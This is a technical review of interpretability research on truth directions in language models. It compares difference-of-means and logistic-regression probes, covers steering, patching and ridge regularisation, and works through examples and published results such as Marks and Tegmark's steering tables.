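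Later layers may also counteract steering. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer almost completely cancelled some directions and amplified others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering has to overcome this correction, but they did not test this. If they are right, equal pushes along two directions could affect the output differently, depending on how much the next layer cancels or amplifies each one.

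### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe how a swap can succeed along a direction that the model does not use. Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but is disconnected from the output, while h₂ is connected but dormant, meaning it is zero for every input. With a source input of 5 and a base input of 1, we replace the base activation's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's. This direction has no h₃ component.

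1. The hidden units are (5, 0, 5) for the source and (1, 0, 1) for the base.
2. Their components along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The difference of 4/√2 comes entirely from h₁.
3. Adding this difference along v means adding (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5.

The effect requires both units, because the disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs and the dormant unit turns that difference into a change in the output.

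Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the other name mentioned earlier. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the MLP's entire hidden activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a comparable removal.

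Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about distributed representations. They also argue that the removal test rejects h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. Only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of that unit's direction affects the output, and a swap using this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length one, and rescaling the part to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output, so the small network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles.

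The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of only 4.2% in a model that gets about 92% of these sentences right, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may have learned only to produce one particular answer. (Their experiment with names did use held-out sentences.)

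The two groups agree about the residual stream, where both found a direction at the same layer with an interchange accuracy of 70% or more. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps there safer because everything earlier layers have computed at that token passes through it. This is reassuring because truth directions usually come from the residual stream. A difference-of-means direction also has almost no dormant part, because activations along a dormant direction have about the same average on true and false statements. The risk of a misleading result is greatest for a direction inside an MLP that is fitted to the model's output by gradient descent.

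### How much steering effects vary

Genuine steering effects can also vary widely from one input to the next, as Tan and colleagues pointed out in 2024. According to Braun's summary of their results in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reliability depended heavily on the behaviour being steered, some behaviours hardly responded, and vectors often failed when the prompt changed.

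In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They steered along difference-of-means directions fitted with seven kinds of prompt. Every kind worked on average, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. Directions fitted to the same questions with different prompts were sometimes almost at right angles (cosine similarity as low as 0.07) yet steered about equally well, so a strong steering effect doesn't identify a single correct direction.

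Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. One was how closely the differences between paired examples agreed in direction. The other was how well the two classes separated along the difference-of-means line, which Braun and colleagues measured with d′, the distance between the class means relative to the spread within each class.

The second predictor, class separation (d′), makes it harder to treat causal effect as a separate criterion. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and d′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. A d′ of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.983, and a d′ of 6 gives one above 0.9999. Two directions can therefore have similar AUROCs even though one separates the classes twice as widely. If that direction also steers and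 transfers better, its wider separation may explain both results. A comparison of truth directions should match d′ as well as AUROC before concluding that causal effect predicts transfer.

Success in one model is also weak evidence about another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many models showed no improvement. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of late and early layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32% but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%. DoLa does not steer along a truth direction, but it had also looked promising after tests on a single model family.

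In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with the same architecture that was trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning. They steered both models along a probe direction for cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates, and counted how often each model chose the biased answer. In Llama, the rate rose steadily from 31% to 69% as the steering strength went from +5 to −5. In R1-Distill, it fluctuated within a range of only 5 points, although they tried four layers.

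A linear probe could still detect the bias distinction in R1-Distill's activations, so the link between the direction and the output had changed. The model may no longer rely on this direction, or the push may have been too small. Liu and Sreedhar did not calibrate its size to each model, and they say that a calibrated or changing push might still work.

### Which results would count as validation

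Patching a whole activation validates only the site, so researchers also need to measure the effect of each direction at that site separately, using held-out statements from the domain used for fitting.

The most useful measure of causal effect is sufficiency at a matched dose. It can be expressed as a normalised indirect effect, measured by steering both ways at several strengths up to one class gap. The effect should grow steadily with the dose, as it did in Llama, and clearly exceed the effect of equally long pushes along random directions. A difference-in-differences test, which subtracts the change in control outputs, can help rule out general disruption. Researchers should also report how many statements moved the wrong way and check more than one kind of output, because a model's yes/no answer can disagree with the text it generates. A continuous score is best, because the question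 is whether a larger effect goes with a smaller loss of AUROC.

Passing a necessity test is stronger evidence than failing one. If setting the component along a direction to the midpoint between true and false makes the model's verdicts worse, and doing the same along random directions does not, that is good evidence that the model was using the direction or something closely tied to it. If the verdicts don't get worse, the model may have another copy of the information or may have rebuilt it later. Requiring directions to pass this test would therefore exclude some that the model does use, most often in models that store truth redundantly.

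## Why difference of means and logistic regression give different directions

Two directions fitted to the same statements at the same site can both classify well but have very different causal effects, often because they come from different estimators. Difference of means measures how true and false statements differ on average, while logistic regression finds the direction that best separates them. The two methods give the same direction only under special conditions.

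### How the two estimators are related

The difference-of-means direction is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are again the class averages. It takes no account of how widely the activations spread around those averages.

Logistic regression models the log odds that a statement with activation x is true, log(P(true)/P(false)), as w · x + b. Fitting it means finding the w and b that make the actual labels as probable as possible.

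To see how w relates to δ, suppose that the activations in the two classes follow normal distributions with different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. Σ describes how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together.

1. By Bayes' rule, the log odds at x are the log density of the true class minus that of the false class, plus a constant for the class sizes.
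2. Up to a shared constant, the log densities are −½(x − μ⁺)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁺) and −½(x − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁻).
3. Both expressions contain the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels in the subtraction because Σ is the same for both classes.
4. Everything left that depends on x is linear, and the log odds come to (Σ⁻¹δ) · x plus a constant.

With enough data, logistic regression recovers these log odds, so its direction is

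w = Σ⁻¹δ

Marks and Tegmark prove the same relation and note that Σ⁻¹δ is also the direction given by linear discriminant analysis, a much older classification method. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of δ that lie along directions with a lot of variation within each class and enlarges the parts along directions with little. The two estimators give the same direction if the activations vary equally in every direction, or if δ lies along one of the main axes of variation. If the two classes have different covariances, step 3 fails and the formula is only an approximation.

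### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists decoding brain recordings encountered this problem before research on truth directions began. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter, the weights that best extract a signal, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0) because the brain signal never reaches the second sensor, even though the filter gives that sensor as much weight as the first.

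A channel with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the channels are negatively correlated within each class. The best filter is proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first, even though its mean is the same in both classes.

Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting a filter to its pattern, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies to language models. For a single score w · x, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the score. This is Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of the activations with both classes pooled. Pooling the classes adds variance only along δ, so Σₓ equals Σ plus a multiple of δδᵀ. Multiplying Σ by Σ⁻¹δ gives δ, and multiplying δδᵀ by Σ⁻¹δ gives a multiple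 of δ. Under equal covariances, logistic regression therefore finds the filter, and difference of means is the corresponding pattern.

Haufe and colleagues tested how misleading filters can be by simulating 100 data sets with 64 channels, a strong distractor and a signal whose true pattern they knew. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all the classifiers. The covariance of each channel with the label, which for two classes is proportional to δ, also had a correlation in that range.

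In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to recognise which activations from a model's written reasoning produce the right answer when patched into a run without reasoning. They built their steering directions from class averages instead of the probe weights, because the weights also cancel noise.

### A worked example

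Suppose an activation has two coordinates and truth affects only the first. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0). The sentence's formality, which is unrelated to truth, also moves the activation along (0.707, 0.707), with a standard deviation of 2. Each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 0.01. Formality adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to every entry of the covariance matrix Σ, so Σ has 2.01 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere.

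The difference of means is (2, 0), so a probe along it uses only the first coordinate. That coordinate averages 1 for true statements and has a standard deviation of √2.01, or about 1.42. With the cut-off at zero, the probe classifies Φ(1/1.42) ≈ 76% of statements correctly.

Multiplying (2, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives a vector proportional to (2.01, −2). The logistic-regression probe therefore subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which nearly cancels the effect of formality. True statements now average 2.01 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so their average is seven standard deviations from the cut-off and accuracy is practically 100%.

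If we calibrate each steering direction to one class gap, as Marks and Tegmark do, the difference-of-means push is (2, 0) and the logistic-regression push is (1.005, −1.000). If the model's answer rises in proportion to the first coordinate, the first push covers the whole natural gap of 2 and the second covers about half, so their normalised indirect effects are 1.0 and 0.50. The logistic-regression push has a smaller effect partly because it is shorter. If it were also 2 long, its effect would be 0.71.

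Suppose that in a new domain, formality moves the activations along (0.707, −0.707). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first now adds the effects of formality instead of cancelling them. The standard deviation of the logistic-regression score rises from 0.28 to 5.68, and logistic regression's accuracy falls to 64%. The accuracy of difference of means stays at 76%, because formality affects the first coordinate as much as before.

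In this example, logistic regression keeps its near-perfect score if the formality direction doesn't turn. Difference of means becomes the better probe only once that direction has turned about 18° towards the second axis, or 45° towards and past the first. Marks and Tegmark follow a similar logic. They use Σ⁻¹δ to score held-out statements from the training domain, because they know the covariance there, but use plain δ on other data sets.

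The two probes in this example have different AUROCs in their own domain (0.84 for difference of means and 1.00 for logistic regression), so comparing them doesn't yet show whether causal effect adds anything to AUROC. Reducing the standard deviation of formality from 2 to 0.5 brings both AUROCs above 0.999, with normalised indirect effects of 1.0 for difference of means and 0.54 for logistic regression. When formality turns, the AUROC of logistic regression falls to 0.98 while that of difference of means stays the same, so the direction with the larger causal effect transfers better here. Wider separation in the original domain can't explain this, because the classes are closer together along the difference of means direction (d′ of 5.4, against 14.4 for logistic regression).

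### Why difference of means steers so well

The result of 1.0 for difference of means depends little on the details of the example. Suppose the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" is β · x plus a constant, for some unknown vector β. Before any intervention, the average gap in preference between true and false statements is then β · δ. Adding δ to the false statements also raises the preference by β · δ, so the normalised indirect effect is exactly 1 whenever the gap is not zero.

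Real models are not linear, and Marks and Tegmark measured the effect on a different topic from the one used for fitting, so their values can be below 1. But part of the advantage of difference of means comes from how it is calculated. A large effect is weak evidence that δ represents truth, because the same algebra holds if δ mostly reflects some other property that differs between the two classes.

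The research group EleutherAI gives a more general version of this argument. It proves that if the model applies a linear readout β to the activations, and this readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess, then β · δ must be positive, so adding δ moves the readout the right way. For any direction not parallel to δ, some readout that meets the same assumption would move the wrong way. Difference of means is therefore the safest choice when we don't know how the rest of the model uses the activations.

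In the worked example, a model with the readout (1, 2) would get 59% of the original statements right. The logistic-regression push of (1.005, −1.000) would lower that readout by about 1 instead of raising it by 2 as it should, giving a normalised indirect effect of −0.5.

A model could instead have learned to cancel formality the way the logistic-regression probe does. Its readout would then be (2.01, −2), and both pushes would have an effect of 1.0. The two pushes therefore differ in effect only under the assumption that the answer depends on the first coordinate alone, and a model that works this way is right only 76% of the time. When logistic regression steers less well than difference of means, the result may reflect how later layers process the activations more than which direction better measures truth.

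The theorem also doesn't explain why a probe that uses δ should work on new data. EleutherAI mentions experiments, including some of its own, in which such probes were particularly robust to changes in the data, but leaves the explanation to future work.

### When difference of means picks up something else

In the worked example, true and false statements were equally formal on average. Suppose instead that the true statements in the training data tend to be more formal, perhaps because they came from an encyclopedia. True statements now average +2 along the formality direction and false ones −2. Everything else, including their difference along the truth direction, is the same as before.

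The difference of means now includes the differences in both truth and formality. Half of it, the vector from the midpoint to the average true statement, is (1, 0) + 2 × (0.707, 0.707) = (2.41, 1.41), which lies about 30° from the direction that truth affects. The difference of means is 93% accurate in the original domain because formality helps predict the label. Logistic regression barely uses formality. The activations vary a lot along the formality direction within each class, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks that part of δ to almost nothing.

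Suppose the false statements are the formal ones in a new domain. Difference of means then drops to 29% accuracy, well below chance, while logistic regression stays at practically 100%. The causal test does not predict this drop. If the model's answer again depends on the first coordinate, the normalised indirect effect in the original domain is 1.0 for difference of means and only 0.22 for logistic regression.

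| What happens in the new domain | Effect: difference of means | Effect: logistic regression | Accuracy: difference of means | Accuracy: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, unrelated to truth, turns | 1.0 | 0.50 | 76% → 76% | 100% → 64% |
| Formality, linked to truth, reverses its link | 1.0 | 0.22 | 93% → 29% | 100% → 100% |

A researcher who chose the direction with the larger causal effect would pick difference of means in both cases but be right only in the first. In the second case, formality also affects the first coordinate, so the model, like the probe, does poorly on the new statements and would judge only 39% of them correctly. The direction fails partly because it includes formality, which affects the model's answers.

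Logistic regression could ignore formality only because formality varied among the true statements and among the false ones. If every true statement were equally formal and every false one equally informal, both estimators would give the same direction, which would mix truth with formality. Separating the two would then require different data, such as formal falsehoods and informal truths. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about brain recordings, where neither filters nor patterns can separate processes that always occur together.

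Ablation has a similar bias towards difference of means. Removing the part of each activation that lies along δ makes the two class averages equal. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues which implies that no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess on the same data. Removing the logistic-regression direction doesn't have this effect. In the first version of the worked example, where formality had no link with truth, another linear probe could still classify 64% of the statements correctly afterwards.

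Neither estimator is consistently better. In experiments that an independent researcher posted on an online forum in 2026, both estimators usually gave directions that could detect and steer refusal or sycophancy, but the directions behaved differently under ablation. Ablating the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy in a Llama model, but ablating the logistic-regression direction did not. For refusal, ablating either direction worked in one model, only the logistic-regression direction worked in another, and neither worked reliably in a third.

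Confounding may explain some of the failures of difference of means. In the model where only logistic regression had worked, the researcher removed the largest axis of within-class variation from the activations and recalculated the difference of means. Ablating the new direction did reduce refusals. But neither behaviour studied concerns truth, and other layers may have restored some of what the ablations removed.

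### Directions between the two

The formula w = Σ⁻¹δ assumes that Σ is known and has an inverse. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and researchers often have fewer labelled statements than coordinates. The estimated Σ then has no inverse, and some direction will separate the training statements perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker explain that, in this case, logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin direction as its penalty shrinks to zero. This direction leaves the widest possible gap between the closest true and false examples, and it depends heavily on a few unusual statements.

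Adding a penalty λ makes the calculation possible again and produces a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, λI dominates Σ and the direction is approximately δ. As λ shrinks, the correction for within-class variation grows. In the first version of the worked example, w_λ is proportional to (2.01 + λ, −2). Setting λ to 2.01, the average variance of the two coordinates, gives an accuracy of 92% in the original domain and 68% after formality turns, with a normalised indirect effect of 0.80. All three figures lie between those for logistic regression and difference of means.

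Sadeghi and Becker tested how well directions in this family work for probing and steering truthfulness and positive or negative sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the steering strength for each direction so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The directions near the probing end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with δ. For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21% to 64% as strongly as difference of means.

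They also tested a simple explanation, that only the part of a push along δ changes the model's behaviour. They used it to predict how the steering effect would vary along the family. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of model and concept. However, the predictions were too low for the Gemma model and for some of the intermediate directions on sentiment, so other parts of the push sometimes matter too. The assumption that later layers respond mainly along δ therefore looks like a fair first approximation for these models.

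### Regularisation and causal effect

Emneby and colleagues found that, for probes that predict a number, the size of the penalty can determine whether the probe's direction has any causal effect. Their formula for the weight on each uncorrelated direction, w = c / (σ² + λ/n), applies the same kind of correction as the family above, one direction at a time. As the penalty λ grows, the weights become proportional to c, the covariance with the target. With a two-valued target, the weights would then point along the difference of means.

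The formula also shows how much chance can distort an unpenalised probe. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and there are n = 8,000 examples. If the activations have standard deviation σ along a direction unrelated to the target, their chance covariance with the target will typically be about σ/√n, which gives the direction an unpenalised weight of about 1/(σ√n). This weight is 0.011 when σ = 1 and 1.1 when σ = 0.01, so the direction with less variance gets a hundred times the weight even though both are unrelated to the target. With λ = 10,000, the weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.0001, and the direction with less variance gets the smaller weight.

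Emneby and colleagues tested this in two settings. The first was the Llama-2-7B experiment on birth years, which used 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and layer 8 activations at the last token of each name. The second was a small transformer with four layers and 64 numbers in each activation, trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model has to track how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities, called the belief state, were the probe's target.

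The small model is useful because the correct response to an intervention is known exactly. The researchers steered it from three starting beliefs towards 496 target beliefs and compared its predictions with those each target belief implies. They could also list every sequence of up to eight symbols, so their main probes had no sampling error.

In both settings, they fitted an unpenalised probe and a series of ridge probes that differ only in λ. They kept the ridge probe whose interventions came closest to the correct output. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which finds a plane for the belief state instead of a single direction.

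| Setting | Method | Error in predicting the target | Error in the output after intervention | Variance of activations along the direction | Angle to distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Unpenalised | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
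| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

As in Llama, the best predictor in the small model had almost no causal effect. In both settings, the unpenalised probe was nearly at right angles to the direction found by distributed alignment search, while the chosen ridge probe came within 30° of it. This agreement is informative because every ridge probe was fitted only to predict the target, and interventions were used only to choose among about a dozen of them.

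The error after intervention fell as the regularisation strength λ increased, then rose again. In Llama, the ridge direction first turned towards the one from distributed alignment search, then away from it. The chosen ridge probe put little weight on the main axis of variation in Llama's activations, which had a variance of 25,570, so it was not simply picking out the direction of largest variance.

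Emneby and colleagues also examined how the weight of the unpenalised probes was spread across directions. In the small model, one direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the squared weight. In Llama, the weight was spread over many directions, each with little effect on the output. To test whether some combination of them had a large effect, the researchers ran distributed alignment search on the 100 most heavily weighted directions, which held about 35% of the squared weight. They found no combination that affected the output.

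The results most relevant to transfer come from a separate check on held-out data, with probes refitted on 80% of the examples. In Llama, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the fitting examples to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. A held-out test would therefore have ruled out the inert, unpenalised probe without any intervention. In the small model, steering along the unpenalised probe's direction also did nothing, but its held-out error was only 0.0004, against 0.005 for the ridge probe. Researchers relying on held-out error there would have picked the inert probe instead of the ridge probe that interventions would have led them to choose.

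In the small model, a probe generalised well to unseen examples without having any causal effect. But those examples came from the same process as the fitting data, so this is weak evidence about how a probe would perform in a new domain. The activations barely vary along the inert direction, and a slight shift along it in a new domain could overwhelm the signal the probe uses. Emneby and colleagues did not test this. They also probed for birth years and belief states, whereas most truth probes use logistic regression on two classes. As a next step, they suggest using interventions to choose the penalty for logistic probes.

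## Probes with similar accuracy and unequal steering effect

Researchers trying to make a model's answers more truthful found that difference-of-means directions steer better than logistic-regression directions, though they could not yet explain why. This became relevant to detection when Marks and Tegmark found that directions with very different steering effects could be about equally accurate on new kinds of statements.

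### Steering attention heads towards the truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, probes on its activations distinguished true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. The researchers tried to narrow this gap by steering the model as it generated text.

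Their method changes the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring information from other tokens into the residual stream. It has four steps:

1. Pair each of the 817 questions with its true and false reference answers, and save every head's output at the last token of each pair.
2. Fit a logistic-regression probe to each head, and rank the heads by accuracy on held-out pairs.
3. Keep the best heads. For each one, choose a direction θ of length one and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's output along θ.
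4. At every token of the model's answer, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head, where α sets the strength.

The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy, while many others did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads. They therefore used labels alone to decide where to steer, and used interventions only to compare directions and strengths.

For that comparison, they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". They tuned α separately for each direction. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far steering shifted the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

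| Direction | Score on TruthfulQA | Shift in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Difference of means raised the score by 11.8 points and logistic regression by only 4.3, but the two pushes did not disturb the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker note that the divergence measuring this disturbance grows with the square of the push's size when the push is small, which would make the difference-of-means push about twice as strong as the other. Part of the advantage of difference of means is that the model could be pushed harder along its direction before the answers got worse.

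The gains were larger in two chat models built on LLaMA. With difference of means, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna.

Li and colleagues then applied the same directions and settings to three other datasets without retuning. Accuracy at picking the right answer rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. The larger gains reported above used a different measure. When LLaMA-7B had to pick an answer on TruthfulQA, difference of means raised its accuracy by only 3.1 points, from 25.7% to 28.8%. Compared with that gain, steering showed no obvious loss of effect on Natural Questions and MMLU.

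That is evidence that steering transfers, but Li and colleagues did not measure how well either kind of direction detects falsehoods in the other datasets. They also did not measure how well the difference-of-means directions classify answers, so we don't know whether the two kinds, which differ in steering effect, are equally accurate.

They did find that probe accuracy was a useful guide to where to steer. Shifting every head scored 35.4%, while shifting only the heads with the most accurate probes scored 42.3%. They did not compare these heads with ones chosen by patching, so the experiment doesn't show whether patching would have found better sites.

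### Five training sets and one steering test

Marks and Tegmark measured both properties for the same estimators. They chose the site by patching, as described earlier, and repeated this in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, information about the whole statement was concentrated at its final punctuation. In the 70B model, this was true for city sentences but not for Spanish translations, so the evidence for the site is weaker in that model.

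"The Geometry of Truth" used datasets built mostly from rigid templates, including statements about city locations, Spanish vocabulary and the relative size of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". Three datasets from earlier work tested whether the results held for more varied and sometimes ambiguous claims. A final dataset contained no factual claims, only passages ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

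Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on five training sets and tested them on all the true/false sets. In the 7B model, difference of means was less accurate than logistic regression. In the two larger models, the different kinds of probe transferred about equally well. For example, every kind of probe fitted on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, although the two topics are almost unrelated.

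They then steered the 13B and 70B models on the Spanish statements. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the normalised indirect effect of pushing false statements towards true, and the second is the effect of pushing true statements towards false.

| Fitted on | 13B, difference of means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
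| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 1.01 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

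The city directions in the 13B model give the clearest contrast. Steering along the difference-of-means direction closed 77% of the gap between false and true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction. Yet Marks and Tegmark describe the accuracies of their probes on these same Spanish statements as very similar. In this comparison, the steering test did not help predict which direction would classify new statements more accurately.

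The gap in steering effect between difference of means and logistic regression mostly disappears in the 70B model. Averaged over the four true/false training sets and both ways of steering, the effect in the 13B model was 0.72 for difference of means and 0.24 for logistic regression. In the 70B model the averages were 0.83 and 0.79, and logistic regression was slightly ahead in two of the eight comparisons. With so small a difference, the 70B results are of little use for testing whether steering effect predicts how well the probes work on new data.

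Pooling the two models would be a mistake, because model size could account for both steering effect and transfer. Logistic-regression directions have much larger effects in the bigger model, and Marks and Tegmark also report that probes transfer better in bigger models. Effect and transfer would therefore appear to rise together across the two models.

The 13B result is also weaker evidence against the idea that steering effect predicts transfer than the gap in steering effect suggests. Both probes classify nearly all of the new statements correctly, so there is little difference in transfer to predict. Marks and Tegmark also applied the covariance correction to difference of means when they measured its accuracy in its own domain, but not when they steered. That accuracy therefore belongs to a different direction from the one they steered with, and the loss between domains can't be calculated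 for either direction alone. Both estimators used the site that patching had picked, so the comparison doesn't test whether patching helps to find sites where probes transfer.

### A likelihood direction that steers answers about truth

The direction in the last row of the table was fitted on likely and unlikely text, without truth labels. Yet in the 13B model, its difference-of-means version had an effect of 0.70 on false statements. That is nearly the same as the effect of the direction fitted on "larger than" comparisons (0.71) and more than twice that of any logistic-regression direction fitted on true and false statements.

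The likelihood direction was a poor truth detector. Probes fitted on likelihood did well on some datasets, including the Spanish one, but worse than chance on others, particularly those where true statements tend to be unlikely text. This direction would still rank above several that detect truth far better if the 13B directions were ranked by how well they turn false answers into true ones.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test statements may explain the result. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish set, so the model may be judging statements partly by how familiar they sound, as in the earlier hypothetical example. Marks and Tegmark still list the result among their open questions.

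The effect also depends on the estimator. Logistic regression fitted on the same likely and unlikely text had an effect of only 0.05, so separating likely from unlikely text was not enough to give a direction a large steering effect. The reasons why the two estimators differ also apply here.

On the affirmative set alone, a likelihood direction is almost as likely to succeed as a truth direction. A better test would repeat the steering on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89. A direction that changed verdicts correctly on both sets would be a stronger candidate for a truth direction.

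### Higher accuracy with a smaller effect

In the other anomaly, fitting on "smaller than" comparisons as well as "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish statements but reduced their steering effect in the 13B model. The effect of difference of means fell from 0.71 to 0.26 in one direction and from 0.79 to 0.53 in the other, and the effects of logistic regression fell too. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising, given the gain in accuracy. Adding negated sentences to the city set, by contrast, increased the effects.

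Their plots of the activations suggest a possible explanation. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separate along almost the opposite direction to "smaller than" statements. Suppose the two differences of means are (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first coordinate tracks truth in both sets and the second reverses. Pooling equal numbers of statements from each set gives (1, 0), and two things follow:

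- The pooled probe ignores the coordinate that reverses, so it should be more accurate on new topics.
- The calibrated push is much shorter, 1 instead of about 3.2. If the model's answers about Spanish words respond to the second coordinate at half the strength of the first, the total push on the answer falls from 2.5 to 1.

In this example, the coordinate that makes the direction worse at detection also gives it most of its steering effect. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits two other results. In the 70B model, the two kinds of comparison separate along a common direction, so pooling them should cancel little. The steering effect of the difference-of-means direction barely changed (0.67 to 0.66). City sentences and their negations also come to separate along similar directions in the later layers of the 13B model, which may be why combining them did not shrink the effect.

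In the 70B model, the difference-of-means direction fitted on cities and negated cities had a larger effect on false statements (0.81) than any other direction. But it performed poorly as a probe, and Marks and Tegmark list this among the results they can't explain.

These comparisons involve different training data, so they don't isolate causal effect the way comparing two estimators on the same data does. They do rule out fitting directions on several datasets and keeping the one with the largest steering effect, because for "larger than" comparisons in the 13B model, that rule would have picked the less accurate probe.

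### Equal detection beyond truth, and unequal detection within it

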